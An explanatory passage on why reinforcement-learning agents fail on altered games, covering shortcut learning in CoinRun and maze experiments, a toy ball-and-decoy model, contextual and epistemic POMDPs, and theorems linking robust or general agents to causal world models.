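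The result is also a problem for the claim that the test is unfair, because these agents trained on 100,000 different levels and still learned a shortcut. Defenders of that claim can correctly point out that the levels never varied the coin's position, but this means varied training helps only if the designers know in advance what to vary. Here, designers who already suspected the problem could easily have added a few levels with randomly placed coins.

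Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find a piece of cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze. When the cheese moved in the test, the agents still went to the corner. The researchers then trained other agents with the cheese anywhere within a region around the corner, which they made larger and larger. Going to the corner now sometimes missed the cheese, so the agents had both the data and the reward to learn better, but they kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large. The failure therefore comes partly from what these methods learn easily, and not only from a lack of varied data.

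A version with keys and chests gives similar evidence. The agent earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half of the keys were useless. Sometimes it tried to reach the keys shown in its inventory display. Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent learned to value keys because it came across them more often than it earned the reward for a chest.

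In some cases, though, the training leaves no single right answer. One agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line, then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Nothing in its training showed whether colour or shape mattered, so a person with the same experience could reasonably have chosen either. Langosco and colleagues didn't test people on any of these games. People would probably do better than the agent with the moved coin, because they know from other games that coins are for collecting.

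## What one fixed game can teach in principle

An agent that has only been rewarded for reaching a yellow diagonal line cannot learn whether the colour or the shape mattered. A fixed Atari game leaves many such ambiguities, because many features on the screen always appear together. Simple arithmetic shows which of them more training can resolve. Two recent theorems also connect an agent's ability to cope with change to what it must have learned.

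### A ball and a decoy

Suppose a ball falls down a screen with ten columns, and the player has to place a paddle in the column where it lands. The ball is equally likely to land in any column. A catch scores 1 and a miss scores 0. The screen also shows a decoy, a coloured square that has no effect on the ball. In training, the decoy is always in the ball's column.

A policy that follows the ball and one that follows the decoy both score 1.0 in training. If a tester then puts the decoy in a random column, the first policy still scores 1.0, but the second scores 0.1 because the decoy is in the right column only one time in ten.

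Now let the decoy's column be random, and independent of the ball, in a share f of the training games. The decoy policy catches every ball in the other games and one in ten of these, so

score of the decoy policy = (1 − f) × 1 + f × 0.1 = 1 − 0.9f.

| Share of games with an independent decoy (f) | Following the ball | Following the decoy | Advantage of the ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
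| 0.02 | 1.0 | 0.982 | 0.018 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.55 | 0.45 |

At f = 0, a billion more games would not help, because the two policies earn the same reward in every game. Which policy the agent learns depends on factors such as its random starting weights, its network design, and whether the ball or the decoy is easier to detect. Pong is close to this case, since the opponent's paddle almost always lines up with the ball.

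At f = 0.02, the ball policy earns only slightly more reward than the decoy policy. Over 100 games, the decoy policy still has a 16% chance of never missing. Over 1,000 games, that chance is practically zero, so a learner with enough data could find the better policy. This fits the CoinRun result, where randomly placing the coin in 2% of levels made agents go for it far more reliably. Real games have noisier rewards than this one, so an advantage of 0.018 would be harder to detect in them.

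Even at f = 0.5, reward only selects a way of playing. An agent can follow the ball perfectly without knowing why the decoy is harmless. Reward also can't teach the agent whether a feature that stayed constant, such as the paddle's height, matters.

The player's own actions are an exception. An agent can try different joystick moves, so a single game can teach it how the paddle responds and that a missed ball is lost. But the agent can't move the decoy or raise the paddle.

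### A family of games

To study changes like these, researchers need a way to describe many versions of a game at once. They usually describe one game as a Markov decision process (MDP), which lists the possible states, the actions, the reward for each step, the probabilities of the starting states, and the probability T(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′.

*A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes a family of games as a contextual MDP, which is an MDP with a set C of contexts and a probability p(c) for each. The program draws one context at the start of each game and keeps it until the game ends. The context can change the rewards, the transition probabilities, the starting state and the picture, but not the set of actions. In Procgen, the context is the level's seed. In a family of Breakout games,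 it could be the height of the paddle.

A policy π has an average score on any subset C′ of the contexts,

R(π, C′) = sum over c in C′ of p′(c) × (expected total reward of π in game c),

where p′ is p rescaled so that the probabilities in C′ add up to 1. In what Kirk and colleagues call zero-shot policy transfer, an agent trains for a fixed number of steps on a set C_train, and the aim is the highest possible R(π, C_test) on a test set.

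Ordinary Atari research trains and tests agents in the same context, so the generalization gap is always zero, whatever the agent has learned. Testing on an altered game uses a different context from training, and the definition doesn't specify any relationship between the two.

Suppose that f = 0 in training for the decoy game and that there are two possible test games, both with the decoy in a random column. Catching the ball scores in the first, and catching the decoy scores instead in the second. Both games fit the training data perfectly. The ball policy scores 1.0 in the first game and 0.1 in the second, and the decoy policy does the reverse, so each averages 0.55. No policy can beat that average without information about which game it is in. A person would choose to catch the ball, but that preference comes from experience with other games.

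Kirk and colleagues make the same point in general terms. They think it is almost certainly impossible to prove any guarantee about learning from the contextual MDP alone, because it is easy to design families in which nothing learned in training applies to the test. A method that generalizes better in some families may do worse in others. Researchers therefore have to assume some link between training and test contexts.

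The most common assumption is that the training and test games come from the same distribution, as Procgen's levels do. One Atari configuration is then a sample of only one game, and a tester who raises the paddle isn't drawing from that distribution anyway. Other assumptions are about the games' structure. In a block MDP, each screen is a picture of a simpler underlying state, so two games can look different but be the same underneath. A learner that could use this would ignore a harmless rectangle in the background. In a factored MDP, the state splits into parts, and what happens to each part depends on only a few others.

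Schema Networks relied on a related assumption, that the same local rules apply everywhere on the screen. They could apply what they learned from one layout of Breakout to others because the assumption held in those layouts too.

The survey also recommends that benchmarks combine generated levels with factors that researchers can set directly. The share f is such a factor. Researchers couldn't tell from a list of seeds how often the ball and the decoy diverge, but by setting f they can measure how much variety an agent needs.

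### Not knowing which game it is

Training on a small number of levels causes a problem that image recognition doesn't have, even when the training and test levels come from the same source. According to *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (2021), an agent trained on a few levels is uncertain about a new one, which makes the game partially observed. Even if the whole level is on the screen, the agent doesn't know which member of the family of levels it is playing. The paper calls this problem an epistemic POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process), where "epistemic" means that the uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, not from chance in the game.

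Suppose every level has two doors, one with an exit behind it worth 1 point, and a window that shows which door is right. Looking through the window subtracts 0.1 points. Every level also has its own wallpaper. An agent that has trained on 50 levels can learn the correct door for each wallpaper, so going straight there scores 1.0 and looking first scores only 0.9. In a new level, where the wallpaper is unfamiliar, going straight to a door scores 0.5 on average, while looking first still scores 0.9.

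If opening the wrong door also loses the agent 100 points, going straight to the memorized door averages 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−100) = −49.5 on new levels, and larger penalties lower the average without limit. The policy's training score stays perfect however large the penalty is. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* proves more generally that the policy that is best on the training levels can be arbitrarily worse on new ones. Looking through the window is never the best move for a player who already knows the level, so training on memorized levels gives the agent no reason to look.

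Agents seem to recognize their training levels. In *DRED*, Garcin, Doran and colleagues (2024) trained PPO agents on 200 levels of each Procgen game, then trained a linear probe to identify the current level from activity inside the agent's network. The probe was right 49% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random guessing. The generalization gap tended to be larger when levels were easier to identify, with a correlation of 0.6 across games and training methods. This correlation makes it more likely that the agents used the information and had learned partly separate policies for different levels.

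*Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* also uses a guessing game, in which the agent must name what is in a picture and sees the same picture again after each wrong guess. Suppose a new picture is a shirt with probability 0.6 and a coat with probability 0.4. With only one guess, "shirt" is the best answer, and the agent doesn't need to keep track of how sure it is. With repeated guesses, an agent that always gives its most likely answer never finishes in the 40% of cases where the picture is a coat, because it keeps saying "shirt". An agent that picks at random with those probabilities needs two guesses on average. One that remembers its mistakes needs 1.4, because it tries "coat" if "shirt" is wrong.

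An agent that knows the label of every training picture needs only one guess, so it gains nothing from learning to change its guess. This may help explain Keshari's result for Miner, where choosing actions at random according to their probabilities worked better than always taking the most likely one. The paper suggests training an ensemble of policies to handle the uncertainty, and reports that this generalized better on Procgen than existing methods.

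The difficulty is greatest for an agent that trains on one fixed game. The game is always the same, so the agent gets no reward for checking which one it is playing. A standard DQN also couldn't act on what it found out. Its weights are frozen and its input covers only four frames, so a moment after missing a ball it has no record of the miss, whereas people who play an altered game remember.

### Agents that cope with every change

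In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) asked what an agent must have learned if it does cope with changes.

Their causal model is a network of arrows from causes to effects, with a probability for each value of a variable given its direct causes. It can be used to predict what follows from changing a variable by hand, as well as from observing it. In the decoy game with f = 0, if you see the decoy in column 3, you know the ball is there too, but if you put the decoy there yourself, you learn nothing about where the ball is.

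A local shift changes a variable by a rule that depends only on that variable's own value, such as setting it to a fixed value or adding a constant. Raising the paddle by ten pixels is one example. A mixture of local shifts applies one of several at random, with given probabilities. An agent's regret is the difference between the expected reward of the best possible policy and the agent's own expected reward.

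The theorem is as follows. If an agent has a regret of at most δ under every mixture of local shifts to the variables in its environment, its policies determine an approximate causal model of that environment, with

|estimated P(variable | its causes) − true P(variable | its causes)| ≤ γ(δ),

where γ(0) = 0 and γ grows in proportion to δ while δ is small. An agent with no regret therefore determines the true model exactly. For other agents, some weak causal links may be impossible to recover. The result doesn't depend on how the agent was built or trained, so it holds for model-free agents too.

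It does depend on several assumptions:

- The agent's decision must not affect the parts of the environment that determine its reward. This covers prediction and classification but not ordinary game play. In Breakout, the paddle changes the path of the ball.
- The best policy must depend on the probabilities in the environment, so that some shifts change it.
- Each variable has finitely many values, and the theorem holds for "almost all" environments. The exceptions need finely tuned probabilities.
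- The agent must cope with shifts to all the variables, including ones it can't observe. Richens and Everitt also let it know which shift has occurred.

The second assumption excludes the decoy game as described above. If the ball is visible, following it is the best policy wherever the ball and the decoy are. An agent could therefore be perfectly robust in that game without knowing what determines the decoy's position. Robustness requires causal knowledge only when the agent has to infer something it can't see.

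Suppose there are two columns, and a curtain hides everything until the player has placed the paddle. The agent is told only how the game has been altered. A researcher wants to find out how likely the ball is to fall on the left when someone fixes the decoy there, but can only watch where the agent puts its paddle. The true probability is 0.8.

If the researcher fixes the decoy on the left, a perfect agent goes left, and if the researcher makes the ball fall on the right, it goes right. The researcher then mixes the two changes, fixing the decoy with probability q and otherwise making the ball fall on the right. Going left succeeds with probability 0.8q and going right with probability 1 − 0.8q. These are equal at q = 0.625, so the agent goes right below that value and left above it. The researcher finds the switching point by trying many values of q, and calculates

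p = 1 / (2q) = 1 / 1.25 = 0.8.

The researcher infers this probability from the agent's choices, then fixes the decoy on the right and infers it again. If the probability is still 0.8, moving the decoy doesn't move the ball; otherwise, it does. The full proof repeats this procedure, working back from the variables that affect reward to their causes, until every link is recovered.

An agent with some regret switches less precisely. If it can lose up to 0.05, it may switch anywhere between q = 0.594 and q = 0.656, so the estimate of p can fall anywhere between 0.76 and 0.84. Richens and Everitt also tested the procedure on simulated agents in 1,000 randomly generated environments with two hidden variables.

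They expect the theorem to extend to tasks in which the agent's actions change the environment, because they excluded such tasks mainly to simplify the proofs. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later paper titled *Agents robust to distribution shifts learn causal world models even under mediation*, where "mediation" is the technical term for this case.

### What a failure rules out

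This theorem shows that a robust agent must have an approximate causal model, so an agent without one must fail under some shift. The theorem doesn't support the no-causal-model claim, because it leaves open whether an agent that fails has a causal model.

Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that anyone who has the causal model can work out the best policy for every shift, and that a slightly inaccurate model gives a policy with small regret. This comes closer to the second premise of the no-causal-model claim, that an agent able to predict the effects of a change will go on playing well. However, the theorem shows only that the model contains enough information to find a good policy. A particular network might have that information and not use it well.

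A failing agent may therefore lack an accurate model, the ability to turn that model into actions, or knowledge of what has changed. The last is a serious possibility in the Atari tests, because the agent has to work out the change from unfamiliar pixels, whereas Richens and Everitt tell their agent which shift has occurred. Gamrian and Goldberg's Breakout agent played well once a translator removed the rectangle from its screen.

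An agent that fails on an altered game is not robust to every local shift. If it fails when the paddle is raised, the theorem gives no reason to think it has a complete model of Breakout. It may still have learned part of one. Richens and Everitt expect agents that are robust to fewer shifts to have some causal knowledge, though less than the full model.

Success on an altered game is evidence of causal knowledge only if the change requires the agent to play differently. The default Freeway agent did no worse when collisions were penalized more heavily, but avoiding cars was already the right policy, so the agent may not have needed to know about the new penalty.

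The theorem also offers some support for the unfair-test reply. Richens and Everitt point out that an agent can't learn a causal model if its training data don't identify one, however strong the incentive. For example, a program that learns to predict labels from features can, with unlimited examples, learn exactly how often each label occurs with each feature. But these frequencies generally don't show whether the labels cause the features or the other way round. To work that out, the program needs further assumptions or data from a changed environment. An agent trained on the decoy game with f = 0 is in a similar position, and its failure when the decoy moves may show only that it learned what it could from its data.

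### New goals in the same game

The goal can also change while the environment stays the same, as in Lake and colleagues' list of new goals for Frostbite. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem about agents that can pursue many goals. In that paper, a world model is an approximation of the transition probabilities T(s′ | s, a). Unlike the 2024 theorem, this one covers agents whose actions change the environment.

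The agent receives a goal along with the state of the game. A goal can be a sequence of up to n steps, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between two such sequences. The agent's failure rate δ is at most some fixed value, which means that its chance of achieving any of these goals is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. The environment has finitely many states, every state is reachable from every other, the rules don't change, and the agent sees the full state and acts without randomness. Anyone who has the agent's policy can then estimate every transition probability P with an error of at most

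√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For a perfect agent and a transition that happens half the time, the error is at most 0.1 if n = 51 and 0.05 if n = 201. If the agent's failure rate is 0.5, the limit for n = 51 rises to 0.14. An agent that handles longer goals must therefore have a more accurate model, even if it often fails.

The proof again relies on choices between two options. Suppose an agent must attempt a jump 100 times and commit in advance to succeeding either at most k times or more than k times. If the jump works 40% of the time, a good agent commits to "more than k" when k is small and "at most k" when k is large, switching near k = 40. With more attempts, the switch point gives a more precise estimate of the jump's success rate.

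The result doesn't extend to agents that optimize only for their next step. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be optimal for every goal it must achieve immediately, even though its policy gives no information about the size of any transition probability. Roughly, the agent only has to rank its actions by their chance of success, not estimate those chances. It would choose a jump that works 90% of the time over one that works 80% of the time, and it would make the same choice if the figures were 20% and 10%.

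Neither result shows whether an Atari agent must contain a world model. With a discount of 0.99, a DQN agent takes account of rewards about 100 steps ahead. It isn't short-sighted in this sense, so the result about short-sighted agents doesn't show that it can do without a world model. But its only goal is the score, so the theorem doesn't show that it must contain one. An agent that could pursue all of Lake and colleagues' Frostbite goals about as well as possible would be much closer to the kind the theorem describes.

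Even a world model in this sense would not be enough for every altered game. Richens and colleagues show that coping with new environments takes strictly more knowledge than coping with new goals. If two things on the screen always change together, an agent that can predict the pair can plan for any goal without knowing which one drives the other. It needs to know that only if someone changes one of them separately, as a tester does by moving the decoy.

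Richens and colleagues add that the theorem shows only that a model can be recovered from the agent's policy, not that the agent plans with it. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random, to environments they can't fully observe, and to less capable agents than the original theorem required.

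In the 2025 paper, Richens and colleagues trained agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, then recovered a world model from each agent's choices. Every agent failed completely at some of the goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about its model. The recovered models were still accurate on average, and became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals. The environment was tiny compared with an Atari game, but in it, agents could fail completely at some tasks and still have policies that encoded most of the rules.
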